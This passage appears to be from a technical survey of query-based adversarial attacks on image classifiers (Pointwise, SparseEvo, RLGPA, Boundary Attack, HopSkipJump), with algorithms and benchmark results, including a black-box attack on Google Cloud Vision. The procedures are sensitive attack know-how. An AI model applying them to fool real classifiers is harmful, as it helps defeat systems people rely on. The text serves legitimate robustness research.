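Schott and colleagues measured how many pixels the attack had to change on six classifiers. These included a plain convolutional network, a similar network that rounds its input to black and white, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. They also included a network that Madry and colleagues trained adversarially, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

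The last two were versions of the researchers' own defence, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). It trains a separate image generator for each of the ten digits and picks the digit whose generator best reproduces the input. Binary ABS does the same after rounding each input pixel to black or white.

All six classified between 96.9% and 99.1% of unaltered test images correctly. The attack was untargeted.

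| Classifier | Median pixels changed, noise alone | Median pixels changed, Pointwise | Accuracy with up to 12 pixels changed by Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 44 | 9 | 19% |
| Plain network, rounded input | 44 | 11 | 39% |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 10 | 34% |
| Madry and colleagues | 13.5 | 4 | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 36.5 | 82% |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 | 78% |

In the medians, an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as zero changed pixels, and a failed attack counts as infinitely many. The Pointwise row is labeled "10x", which the paper does not explain but which presumably means ten runs per image with the best result kept. Repeating the attack would make sense because the outcome can depend heavily on the order of the resets.

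Most of the noise is unnecessary. The Pointwise medians are 70% to 94% lower than those for noise alone, depending on the classifier. The choice of attack also changes which classifiers look robust. Against noise alone, the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands almost four times as many changed pixels as the plain network, but the Pointwise attack fools either by changing about ten. ABS does better than Binary ABS against noise but clearly worse against Pointwise.

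The result for Madry and colleagues' network is the most surprising, since the researchers regarded it as the best defence of its time. The attack fools it by changing fewer pixels than it needs to change for an undefended network. The network was trained against small changes to every pixel, but turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.0, more than three times the limit in training. Schott and colleagues conclude that the defence is overfitted to the L∞ distance. The Pointwise attack's own results on these six models are mixed when measured by L2 distance.

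All these figures are upper bounds. The only other L0 attack in the study used only noise, and taking the better of the two results for each image lowers just one median, from 36.5 to 36. The study therefore gives no independent evidence of how close the plain network's figure of nine pixels is to the true minimum. The minimum for a targeted attack on the same images would probably be higher.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, provide a bound from the other side, though for a different classifier. Their defence makes many copies of an MNIST image, deletes all but 45 randomly chosen pixels from each, classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. An attacker who changes a few pixels affects only the copies that happen to keep at least one of them. If the attacker changes ρ pixels out of d and each copy keeps k, the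 share of affected copies is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. With d = 784 and k = 45, changing 8 pixels affects 38% of the copies and changing 31 affects 85%. If the correct digit's share of the vote is more than Δ above one half, no change to ρ pixels can overturn the result. The share has to be estimated from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

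For the median image, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the label against any change of up to 8 pixels. When they ran the Pointwise attack on their classifier, it needed a median of 31 pixels, compared with 22 for ABS and 36.5 for Binary ABS. The smallest change that works on a typical image therefore lies between 8 and 31 pixels, and the attack may change close to the minimum number of pixels or almost four times as many. The random vote may account for a small part of the gap. Near a tie, the same image can get different labels on different queries, so the attack may reject a reset that it should have kept.

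## Restoring pixels in groups

The Pointwise attack uses one query per value, even early on, when almost any reset would succeed. An attacker can instead reset a group of values and test them all with a single query. If the label is still t, the whole group stays reset. If not, the attacker undoes all the resets, even though perhaps only one of them changed the label, and tries again with fewer values at a time.

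### How large a group should be

Suppose 1,024 values differ from the original and the target label depends on 16 of them. A group reset succeeds if the group contains none of the 16. Testing every value separately takes 1,024 queries. The table shows an attack that starts with groups of 64 and splits every failed group in half, in the unlucky case where each of the 16 starting groups contains one needed value.

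| Group size | Queries | Successful resets | Values still changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 | 512 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 | 256 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 128 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |

This takes 208 queries, about a fifth of 1,024. The attacker can reduce the average to about 160 by skipping some tests. If one half of a failed group turns out to be unnecessary, the other half must contain a needed value, so the attacker doesn't need to test it whole. If all 16 needed values happen to be in the same group of 64, the first 16 queries restore the other 960 values.

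The best group size depends on the share r of the changed values that the label needs. A random group of g values contains none of them with probability of about (1 − r)^g, so a query restores on average

g(1 − r)^g values

This is largest when g is close to 1/r. At the start of the example r is 1/64, and groups of 64 restore about 23 values per query even though almost two in three fail. Once only 32 values are left, r is 1/2, and groups of one or two restore half a value per query. The attacker doesn't know r, but a failure rate far above two in three suggests that the groups are too large.

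With a flat boundary, by contrast, no single value is strictly needed. If all 1,024 values contribute equally and the label holds as long as 60% of them stay changed, the attack can restore any 409. Six groups of 64 succeed, all later groups of 64 fail, and smaller groups restore the last 25. The attack ends with 615 changed values whatever groups it uses. Grouping therefore saves queries, but the final L0 distance still depends on how unevenly the values contribute to the target label.

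### Random groups

Shi, Wang and Han (2019), in *Curls & Whey*, used groups to trim the result of another attack. Their first stage, Curls, relies on a surrogate's gradients and on the attacked model's loss, so the attack as a whole is not label-only. The trimming stage, Whey optimisation, needs only labels. It works on the perturbation, the difference between the adversarial image and the original, in two steps:

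1. Take all entries where the perturbation has the same value, starting with the largest in absolute terms, and halve them together. Undo this if the image gets its correct label back. Then move on to the next value.
2. Set each entry of the perturbation to zero with a probability of 1%. Undo this if the correct label returns, and repeat with a new random choice.

A targeted version has to undo every change that loses the label t. The first step reduces the L2 distance but not the L0 distance, because halving a change does not remove it. This step also depends on rounding. In ordinary image files, the difference between two colour values can take only 510 nonzero values, so many entries in the perturbation share a value. Without rounding, nearly every entry would form its own group.

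The second step restores randomly chosen values in groups. Each group is 1% of the values that are still changed, so the groups shrink as the attack proceeds. If all 12,288 values of a Tiny ImageNet image have changed, the first group contains about 123 of them. Shi and colleagues allow 40 queries for this step on Tiny ImageNet. If all 40 succeeded, they would restore a third of the values, whereas Pointwise would restore 40 values. In one untargeted test, the two steps together lowered the median L2 distance from 1.11 to 0.84.

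A fixed group size of 1% is too large when many values matter. If the label depends on k values, a random group misses all of them with probability 0.99^k, which is 37% for 100 values and 5% for 300.

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) presents SparseEvo, which uses a smaller share on large images and starts from a real image of the target class. SparseEvo describes each candidate by a mask with one bit per pixel, where 1 means the pixel comes from the starting image and 0 means it comes from the original. A pixel's three colour values change together, so an ImageNet image needs 50,176 bits instead of 150,528 values.

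The attack first makes ten candidates. Each resets a random 0.4% of the pixels, about 200 on ImageNet, and must still have the target label. Every later query tests one new mask, which Vo and colleagues build as follows:

1. Pick two candidates at random, leaving out the best one, and form a mask that takes each bit from either of them with equal probability.
2. Combine this with the best candidate, keeping a pixel changed only if both masks have a 1 there.
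3. Reset a random share of the pixels that are still changed. For targeted attacks, this is 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.
4. Query the image. If it has the target label and is closer to the original in L2 distance than the worst candidate, it replaces that candidate.

These rules limit how much SparseEvo can evolve its candidates. The second step can only remove changes from the best candidate, so every successful new mask becomes the best. After ten successes, the new masks have replaced all the initial candidates, and each older mask contains every change that the best one still has. Combining any of them with the best then returns the best unchanged. If the code follows the published rules, only the random resets make progress from then on, as in Whey's second step. Consistent with this, Vo and colleagues found in tuning tests on untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks that the number of candidates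 had little effect and the share of pixels reset at random mattered more. SparseEvo also shares Pointwise's weakness of never reapplying a removed change to its best image.

The main targeted test of SparseEvo on ImageNet used 200 images, each with five random target classes. Sparsity is the L0 distance divided by the number of entries, so lower is better. Against a ResNet-50, SparseEvo's median sparsity was 0.0511 after 10,000 queries and 0.0076, or about 380 pixels, after 20,000. Pointwise's median was 0.9975 after 20,000.

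Pointwise's sparsity score makes its result look worse than it is because the score counts pixels, and a pixel counts as changed until all three of its colour values are restored. If Pointwise successfully resets 20,000 colour values, it restores 13.3% of the 150,528 in the image. If those resets fall in random order, only 0.133³ of the pixels, or 0.24%, have all three values restored, for a sparsity of 0.9976. Counting each colour value separately would give the same image a score of 0.867, which still leaves most of the values to restore.

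Vo and colleagues also tried Pointwise with fixed-size groups on 100 pairs of ImageNet images. The table gives the mean sparsity, again counted in pixels. The second column, which follows from the image size, is the number of queries needed to test every value once.

| Attack | Queries for one pass | After 1,000 | After 4,000 | After 8,000 | After 12,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
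| Pointwise, single values | 150,528 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Groups of 8 | 18,816 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Groups of 16 | 9,408 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Groups of 32 | 4,704 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Groups of 128 | 1,176 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| SparseEvo | – | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Large groups lead early and then slow down, since after the first pass most of the remaining groups can't be reset without changing the label. Groups of 8 end lowest because their first pass finishes just before the budget runs out. None of these variants shrinks its groups during the attack, so they test only half of the idea. They also reset individual colour values rather than whole pixels, which raises the pixel count because a pixel counts as changed if any of its values is. If the resets are scattered at random, a pixel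 sparsity of 0.35 corresponds to about 0.13 when each value counts separately, still much higher than SparseEvo's 0.01.

The tests also included a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and is a newer design than the convolutional networks in most of this literature. With 10,000 queries and at most 2% of the pixels changed, SparseEvo reached the target class for 80% of the images on the transformer but only 33% on the ResNet-50. With 20,000 queries and the same pixel limit, it succeeded for about 98% on both.

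### Learning which group to test next

Random resets ignore two things that the attacker can know without extra queries: how much each value differs from the original, and which earlier resets failed. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, use both. RLGPA stands for "reinforcement learning-guided granularity planning attack". It has three ways to form and order groups:

- **Smallest differences first.** Sort the changed values by their distance from the original and cut the list into groups. L0 distance counts a tiny change as much as a large one, so these are usually the cheapest to remove.
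- **Largest average difference first.** Form random groups and start with those that differ most from the original.
- **Best record first.** Give each value a score based on earlier resets of the same image, and start with the groups that have the highest average.

The score in the last method is

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

where each count covers all tested groups that included the value. A new value scores 1/2, and one that was in three failed groups and no successful one scores 1/5. A failure may be the fault of another value in the group, so the score is only a guide to what to test next.

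Each group contains 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1% of the values that are still changed, with a minimum of one value. For an ImageNet photograph, groups start at about 600, 300 or 150 values. When 500 changed values remain, groups contain two values or one. RLGPA picks one of seven combinations of order and group size, tests up to 32 groups, keeps the resets that preserve the target label, and then divides the remaining changes into new groups.

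A small neural network makes the choice. Its input is 56 numbers about the progress of the attack, such as the share of values still changed, the remaining budget and the recent results of each combination, with nothing about the picture itself. After each choice, it gets a reward based mainly on how much of the attempted restoration was kept. It keeps learning from one image to the next.

In the targeted CIFAR-10 tests, restoring large groups with the smallest differences first was most productive in the early and middle stages. Once no more than 8% of the initial changes were left, the record of earlier resets became much more useful. At the middle group size, using this record restored 0.459 values per query, compared with 0.096 for the largest differences first and 0.038 for the smallest. When Zhou and colleagues kept the same groups throughout instead of forming new ones, the median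 number of changed values rose from 24.5 to 128.

Learning contributed less than these two components. A fixed rule that always used the record of earlier resets and the middle group size ended at a median of 25.5 changed values, compared with 24.5 for the full method, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.85). A schedule written in advance ended at 30.5, also not significantly worse than the full method (p = 0.11). The network did beat random choices among the seven combinations.

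The fixed rule also has a practical advantage, because the network has to learn from earlier attacks. When Zhou and colleagues reset the network before each image, the median rose to 122.5. In a separate test on 20 images, first training the network on 40 other images lowered the median from 165 to 23. At 2,000 queries per image, that training can take 80,000 queries, which the per-image budget does not include. An attacker with only one image to alter would do better with the fixed rule.

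### Results with and without a target class

Zhou and colleagues compared RLGPA with Pointwise and SparseEvo on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using 100 images per setting, and on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, using 200. The table shows median sparsity, with each colour value counted separately.

| Task | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 0.4224 | 0.0210 | 0.0869 |
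| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 0.2236 | 0.0181 | 0.0085 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 0.7464 | 0.0275 | 0.0116 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 0.6564 | 0.0070 | 0.0034 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 0.0059 | 0.0215 | 0.0033 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.0059 | 0.0215 | 0.0026 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 2,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |

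In the targeted tests at full budget, RLGPA leaves a median of 26 changed values out of 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and about 510 out of 150,528 on ImageNet, roughly half as many as SparseEvo. Pointwise leaves 687 on CIFAR-10 and almost 99,000 on ImageNet. At half the budget on CIFAR-10, however, SparseEvo leaves a quarter as many changes as RLGPA.

RLGPA's lead over SparseEvo is also larger when the result has to be sparser. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, RLGPA reaches a sparsity of 0.05 or less on 99% of the images, and SparseEvo does so on 95%. With a limit of 0.01, the shares are 61% for RLGPA and 25% for SparseEvo. On ImageNet with 20,000 queries and a limit of 0.005, RLGPA succeeds on 75.5% of the images and SparseEvo on 29% for the ResNet-50, compared with 73% and 15.5% for a vision transformer.

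Without a target class, Pointwise has a lower median than SparseEvo in all four rows. Its starting point is the main reason it does so much better here than in targeted attacks. If salt-and-pepper noise fools the classifier by changing 5% of a CIFAR-10 image's values, Pointwise has 154 values to test, and 200 queries are enough to test them all. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class, which differs from the original image in nearly all 3,072 values, more than even 2,000 queries can test. Grouping saves the most queries when there are many unnecessary changes to remove, as at the start of a targeted attack.

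The ranking of Pointwise above SparseEvo is less certain. Vo and colleagues had found the reverse in their untargeted tests, with medians of 0.0049 for SparseEvo and 0.0078 for Pointwise on CIFAR-10 after 500 queries. SparseEvo's 0.0049 is five pixels, while its 0.0215 in the later comparison is 22, so the rerun may not have matched the original attack's performance. Some failures are also not visible in the median. On ImageNet with 5,000 queries, SparseEvo reached a sparsity of 0.01 on 87.5% of the images and Pointwise on 80%.

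The targeted Pointwise results are better than the published attack should allow. If each query resets one value and the starting image differs from the original everywhere, 2,000 queries cannot bring the sparsity on CIFAR-10 below 0.349, and 20,000 cannot bring it below 0.867 on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues report 0.2236 and 0.6564 without explaining how. Restoring a whole pixel per query would not account for all the figures, since 10,000 queries would still leave at least 0.801 on ImageNet and the reported value is 0.7464. Zhou and colleagues may have tested groups of values, or used starting images that already shared many values with the originals. In either case, their version of Pointwise had an advantage over the published one and still finished far behind.

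SparseEvo's targeted medians are easier to trust than RLGPA's because two groups have reported similar values. On ImageNet after 20,000 queries, Vo and colleagues reported 0.0076, and Zhou and colleagues later found 0.0070. RLGPA's figures come from a new preprint, so no second group has checked them, and the samples are small. All these figures are for classifiers that give each image a single label. SegPAR (August 2026) extends such attacks to segmentation models, which label every pixel.

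A low L0 distance also limits the L2 distance. No colour value can change by more than 1, so an image with 26 changed values has an L2 distance of at most √26, or 5.1, from the original. If the changes have a root mean square of 0.3, the distance is 1.5, compared with 16.6 for a CIFAR-10 starting image with the same root mean square difference across all its values. The actual distance may be closer to 5.1, because removing the smallest differences first leaves the larger ones in place.

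## The Boundary Attack, a random walk toward the original

The Boundary Attack adds random noise to an image of the target class, moves the result slightly closer to the original, and keeps it if the classifier still returns the target label. Unlike blending and pixel restoration, it can produce images whose values don't lie between those of the original and the starting image.

### One step of the attack

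Let x be the original, z the current image with label t, and D the L2 distance between them. The unit vector u = (z − x)/D points from the original to the current image. The settings δ and ε control how far the attack moves sideways and inward. One step works as follows:

1. **Draw.** Draw a number for every colour value from a bell curve with mean 0 to form a noise vector η. Remove the part of η that points toward or away from the original, leaving η − (η·u)u, and rescale this to length δD.
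2. **Project.** Add the noise and pull the result back to the old distance: z′ = x + (z − x + η)/√(1 + δ²).
3. **Move inward.** Go a fraction ε of the way to the original: z″ = x + (1 − ε)(z′ − x).
4. **Query.** If the label of z″ is t, continue from z″. Otherwise go back to z and draw again.

The noise is at right angles to the line between the two images, so by Pythagoras, adding it increases the distance to D√(1 + δ²). Dividing by √(1 + δ²) puts z′ on the sphere of radius D around the original, and the inward move leaves z″ at a distance of (1 − ε)D from the original. The attack also clips values outside the valid range. Brendel and colleagues describe the projection in words, and the formulas here follow the code in ARES, another library of attacks.

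### An example in two dimensions

If the original is at (0, 0) and the target class is every point with a height of at least 1, the closest point in the target class is (0, 1). Blending might end at (3, 1), which is 3.16 from the original. Any further move along the straight line to the original drops below height 1 and loses the target label, so blending can't get any closer.

With δ = 0.2, the attack can move sideways in two directions. Moving down leads to (3.14, 0.39), outside the target class. Moving up leads to (2.75, 1.57), which is still 3.16 from the original but well inside the target class. From there, the attack can move straight toward the original as far as (1.75, 1), which is 2.02 from the original.

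The table continues in this way, on the assumption that the attack picks the right sideways direction each time and then moves inward as far as the label allows. The real attack moves inward by the fraction ε, so it needs more steps.

| Successful moves | Position | Distance from the original | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, 1) | 3.16 | – |
| 1 | (1.75, 1) | 2.02 | 36% |
| 2 | (1.15, 1) | 1.52 | 24% |
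| 3 | (0.77, 1) | 1.26 | 17% |
| 4 | (0.49, 1) | 1.12 | 12% |
| 5 | (0.27, 1) | 1.04 | 7% |
| 6 | (0.06, 1) | 1.00 | 3% |

A seventh move of the same size would overshoot the closest point and end slightly farther from the original, so the attack needs smaller steps as it gets closer.

### Adjusting the step sizes

The attack sets δ by testing z′, the image after the sideways move alone. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of the move, about half of all random sideways moves keep the target label. If the share is much lower, the boundary curves too sharply for steps of this size, so the attack reduces δ. If the share is close to half or higher, the attack increases δ.

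When z′ keeps the label, the attack also queries z″, and the success rate of these inward moves determines ε in the same way. A step that uses both tests therefore takes up to two queries. Brendel and colleagues consider the attack finished when ε approaches zero, because it can then make no further progress.

ARES increases the step sizes when more than 50% of recent tests succeed and reduces them when fewer than 20% do. The reference version in Foolbox starts both δ and ε at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5 at each adjustment. The attack stops after 25,000 steps, or earlier if ε falls below 10⁻⁷.

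### Long runs and local minima

In the paper's targeted example, the original is a photograph of a tiger cat and the starting image shows a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, a person sees only a cat, but the network still returns "Dalmatian". A single pair of images is weak evidence of how many queries the attack typically needs.

The attack takes far longer to get as close to the original as it can. In untargeted tests on a ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries over 20 images. The final distances were comparable to those of the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack. Most of the queries brought improvements too small to see.

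Even then, the attack may not find the closest adversarial image. Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted attack ten times on one image, and the runs ended at essentially two different perturbations. Each gives a local minimum, an image from which no small move leads closer to the original while keeping the required label. The attack never accepts a more distant image, so it cannot leave one minimum to reach a better one. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that such random walks have no convergence guarantee. The two minima were at similar distances from the original, so it mattered little which one a run reached, but a test on one image doesn't establish how often this happens. A targeted attack can start from very different photographs of the same class, which may lead to a wider range of minima.

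Brendel and colleagues also tested the attack on networks with defensive distillation, a training method that makes gradients almost vanish. A simple gradient attack failed completely on these networks. For the Boundary Attack, the median L2 distance was about 8% higher on MNIST and 50% higher on CIFAR-10 than for ordinary networks. Brendel and colleagues call the distances "fairly similar", which understates the increase on CIFAR-10, but the defence clearly did not stop the attack.

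### Why random steps are wasteful

In two dimensions, half of the sideways moves point straight toward the best image, but in an image with thousands of values, almost all of them point in irrelevant directions. We can estimate how much this slows the attack by using the flat boundary from the section on blending, where d is the shortest distance from the original to the boundary and θ is the angle between that shortest route and the direction of the current image.

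Let c measure how well a sideways move points toward the target class, from −1 for directly away to 1 for directly toward. If the current image is on the boundary and the steps are small, the new image keeps its label when

ε ≤ δ·c·tan θ − δ²/2

The first term on the right is the gain from the sideways move, and the second is the loss from pulling the image back to the sphere. In two dimensions, c is always 1 or −1. In n dimensions, its typical size is 1/√n, or 0.009 for a Tiny ImageNet image.

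Suppose the blended image is at a distance of 20d, so that tan θ is about 20. With the usual initial setting of 0.01 for both δ and ε, a step succeeds only if c is at least 0.05. This is more than five times the typical size of c, and a random draw exceeds it less than once in ten million tries. The attack therefore has to reduce ε before it can make progress.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) started with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002 instead and found that the attack got stuck less often. This fits the formula, which gives these steps a success rate of about 36% in the Tiny ImageNet example. But the rate falls below 1 in 10,000 once the attack is within 2d of the original.

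Brunner and colleagues also replaced the rules for adjusting the steps. They found that with fewer than 15,000 queries, the success rates were so noisy that the original rules did more harm than good. Their version reduces both step sizes as failures accumulate and restores them after a success or 50 failures in a row. This helps early on but wastes queries after about 10,000, because the attack returns to large steps too often.

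Even perfect step sizes would leave the attack slow. If the attack always used the best δ and moved inward exactly as far as each successful direction allowed, an average query would reduce the distance by a fraction of about

0.2·tan²θ/n

This is 0.65% per query at 20d on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.005% at 2d. The table gives the resulting number of queries from a start at 20d.

| Distance to reach | Tiny ImageNet (12,288 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
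|---|---|---|
| 10d | 230 | 2,800 |
| 5d | 1,200 | 14,000 |
| 2d | 8,700 | 106,000 |
| 1.1d | 53,000 | 650,000 |

These estimates are optimistic, because the best step sizes are unknown in a real attack and real boundaries curve. Even so, they are of the same order of magnitude as the 1.2 million queries Brendel and colleagues measured. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of colour values, so the same attack needs about 12 times as many queries on ImageNet as on Tiny ImageNet.

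### Choosing better random directions

The average gain per query is proportional to the square of the typical size of c, so if the directions point toward the target class three times as well, the attack needs about a ninth as many queries. Brunner and colleagues try to get better directions through biased sampling, which uses three kinds of bias to draw noise that is more likely to help.

**Low-frequency noise.** Ordinary random noise changes each pixel independently. Brunner and colleagues instead use Perlin noise, a computer graphics method that produces smooth, cloud-like patterns. They chose smooth patterns partly because many defences filter out fine-grained noise. Smooth patterns also leave fewer directions to search. If 200 smooth patterns account for 30% of the squared length of the ideal direction on Tiny ImageNet, a random mixture of them has a typical c of √(0.3/200), or 0.039.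 This is about four times the usual value, so the attack needs about one eighteenth of the queries. The same restriction could slow the attack down if the classifier relies mainly on fine texture.

If both photographs have the same blue sky, noise in the sky only adds differences that the attack must later remove. Brunner and colleagues therefore multiply the noise for each value by a mask, |z − x|, which is the current difference between the two images at that value, and then rescale the noise to its previous length. They recalculate the mask at every step.

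**Surrogate gradients.** The attacker computes the gradient of a surrogate model at a point slightly closer to the original than z, where the label is no longer t. After removing the part that points toward or away from the original and rescaling the rest to length 1, the attacker mixes this direction h with the random noise, also of length 1:

η ← (1 − w)·η + w·h

Brunner and colleagues generally had good results with w up to 0.5. At w = 0.5, the two parts are nearly at right angles, so the mixture has a cosine of about 0.71 with h. If h points toward the target class with c = 0.05, the mixture has a c of about 0.035, which is almost four times that of typical noise and nearly always positive. If h is unrelated to the right direction, the random part still makes progress at about half the usual rate, whereas a direct transfer attack would fail because it relies entirely on the surrogate.

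The tests used the same Inception-v3 network, 1,000 images, random target classes and distance limit as *Copy and Paste*. All versions started from the closest available image of the target class, already blended to the boundary.

| Biases used | Success by 1,000 queries | By 5,000 | By 15,000 | Median queries to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 33% | – |
| Surrogate | 6% | 19% | 38% | – |
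| Mask | 4% | 22% | 44% | – |
| Mask and surrogate | 6% | 26% | 49% | – |
| Low-frequency noise | 8% | 31% | 57% | 10,826 |
| Low-frequency noise and surrogate | 8% | 32% | 60% | 10,277 |
| Low-frequency noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| All three | 10% | 48% | 85% | 5,432 |

The first four rows have no median because fewer than half of the attacks succeeded. Used alone, low-frequency noise helps most, raising the final success rate by 24 points, while the mask alone adds 11. Together they add 47 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. In one example, an attack that disguises a picture of a bell as an ocarina, using all three biases reduced the final L2 distance from 18.5 to 4.8.

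The surrogate adds only three to five percentage points to the final success rates and barely changes the median. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to a weak surrogate, because a direct transfer attack from the same network succeeded on only 9% of the images. Their entry in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, which came second in the targeted track, used two surrogates, one of them adversarially trained. In that entry, adding surrogate gradients to low-frequency noise reduced the median distance by a further 37%. This suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the choice of surrogate, though the data set and the attacked models also differed.

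Brunner and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service without knowing its full list of labels. To get an image of a person labeled as a bear, they accepted any top label containing the word "bear" and required that words such as "face" and "person" appear nowhere in the results. The attack met this condition after 346 queries, though the change to the image was still visible. The Boundary Attack can use such a rule because it needs only a yes or no for each image. Accepting several bear labels also makes the task easier than requiring one particular label.

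### Boundary-ODS

Boundary-ODS, by Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, uses surrogates to produce every sideways direction. ODS stands for output diversified sampling. Let g(z) be the list of scores that a surrogate gives to each class for the current image z. The attack draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, collects the weights in a vector w, and computes

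v = ∇(w·g(z)) / ‖∇(w·g(z))‖₂

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, so v is the direction in which this random combination of scores rises fastest. The attack uses v in place of random noise and keeps the projection, inward move and query the same. If there are several surrogates, it picks one at random for each step.

These directions change the classifier's scores much more than random noise does. Tashiro and colleagues applied changes of equal size to images, using a VGG19 as the surrogate and a ResNet-50 as the attacked network. The average distance between the resulting lists of scores was 0.79 with ODS and 0.07 with random noise. A direction that changes the scores more is more likely to cross the decision boundary.

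ODS also searches a much smaller space. Each v is a weighted sum of 1,000 gradients, one for each ImageNet class, so at any given image it lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions instead of 150,528. If that space contained the ideal direction, the typical c would be about 0.03 instead of 0.0026. The real improvement is smaller because a surrogate differs from the attacked network.

Tashiro and colleagues compared the attacks on 300 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, starting each targeted attack from a random image of the target class. The other two attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, estimate useful directions from the attacked model's labels. The table shows median L2 distances for targeted attacks.

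| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 73.9 | 41.9 | 27.1 |
| Sign-OPT | 68.8 | 36.9 | 22.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 65.9 | 34.0 | 18.3 |
| Boundary-ODS, surrogates trained on other classes | 41.7 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Boundary-ODS, standard surrogates | 27.2 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

With standard surrogates, Boundary-ODS gets as close to the original image in 1,000 queries as the unmodified Boundary Attack does in 10,000. Tashiro and colleagues report that it needs fewer than 3,500 queries to match what competing attacks reach in 10,000. But those attacks used no surrogates, while Boundary-ODS used four networks already trained on ImageNet. The comparison also leaves out Brunner and colleagues' attack, so it does not separate the benefit of varied directions from the benefit of having surrogates at all.

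The surrogates don't have to be trained on the classes in the attack. For the fourth row of the table, Tashiro and colleagues trained five small networks on 100 ImageNet classes that did not appear in the test. The final distance was more than twice as large as with the standard surrogates, but less than half of HopSkipJump's. These networks were still trained on labelled photographs from the same collection, so the result does not show how well surrogates trained on very different pictures would work.

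The surrogates must have some training. When Tashiro and colleagues used surrogates with random weights, the directions no longer produced varied scores in the attacked model. Boundary-ODS also needs a gradient from a surrogate at every step, which adds computing time but no queries to the attacked model.

### Using failed steps

The original Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although a failure contains useful information. If the boundary is nearly flat and a small sideways move loses the target label, the opposite move would probably have kept it. *Polishing Decision Based Adversarial Noise With a Customized Sampling* (2020) describes an attack that uses this information by shifting its random draws away from earlier failures. The attack also adjusts the spread of the noise to the difference between the current adversarial image and the original.

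*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) goes further by using the labels of many small random changes to estimate the direction of the boundary before moving. Later label-only attacks have replaced most of the random search with such estimates or with geometric methods, so the results for Brunner and colleagues' attack and Boundary-ODS reflect the state of the field when they were published.

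## Estimating the boundary's direction and searching over rays

HopSkipJump estimates which way the decision boundary faces before each long move. Ray-search attacks instead look for the direction from the original image that reaches the target class in the shortest distance.

### HopSkipJump

Each round of the attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* has four steps:

1. **Search.** Use binary search between the latest image and the original to find an image z that is only just inside the target class.
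2. **Probe.** Add B tiny random changes to z, each to a fresh copy, and query the results. B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number.
3. **Estimate.** Add up the changes that kept the target label, subtract those that lost it, and scale the sum to length 1.
4. **Jump.** Move z in the estimated direction by D/√k, where D is its distance from the original and k is the number of the round. If the new image loses the target label, halve the step until it doesn't.

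The next round starts from the new image and searches back toward the original. As a formula, the estimate before scaling is

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(z + r·e_b)·e_b

Here e₁ to e_B are random vectors of length 1, r is the small probe size, and φ is 1 if the label is t and −1 otherwise. The aim is to approximate the normal, the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary and pointing into the target class.

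On Tiny ImageNet, a random unit direction has a component along the normal that averages 0.007 in size. Subtracting the directions that lost the label makes these components all point the same way, so 100 of them add up to about 0.72. The rest of each direction is random and largely cancels, so the sum has a length of about 10. The estimate therefore has a cosine of about 0.072 with the normal, eight times that of a typical random direction. In general, the cosine is about √(2B/(πn)) for B probes and an image with n colour values, or 0.021 for 100 probes on ImageNet.

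Even a cosine this small is useful at the start of an attack. Let θ again be the angle between the normal and the line from the original to the current image. On a flat boundary, a step of the best length along an estimate with cosine c changes this angle to θ′, where approximately

sin²θ′ = (1 − c²)·sin²θ

If the blended image is at 20 times the shortest distance d, one round with 100 probes brings it to about 11.4d on Tiny ImageNet and 18.5d on ImageNet. The rule for the first jump sets its length to D, which works nearly as well on Tiny ImageNet but gains nothing on ImageNet, because the best step there is only about 0.4D. The attack wouldn't detect this, since it checks the label after a jump but not whether the distance has fallen.

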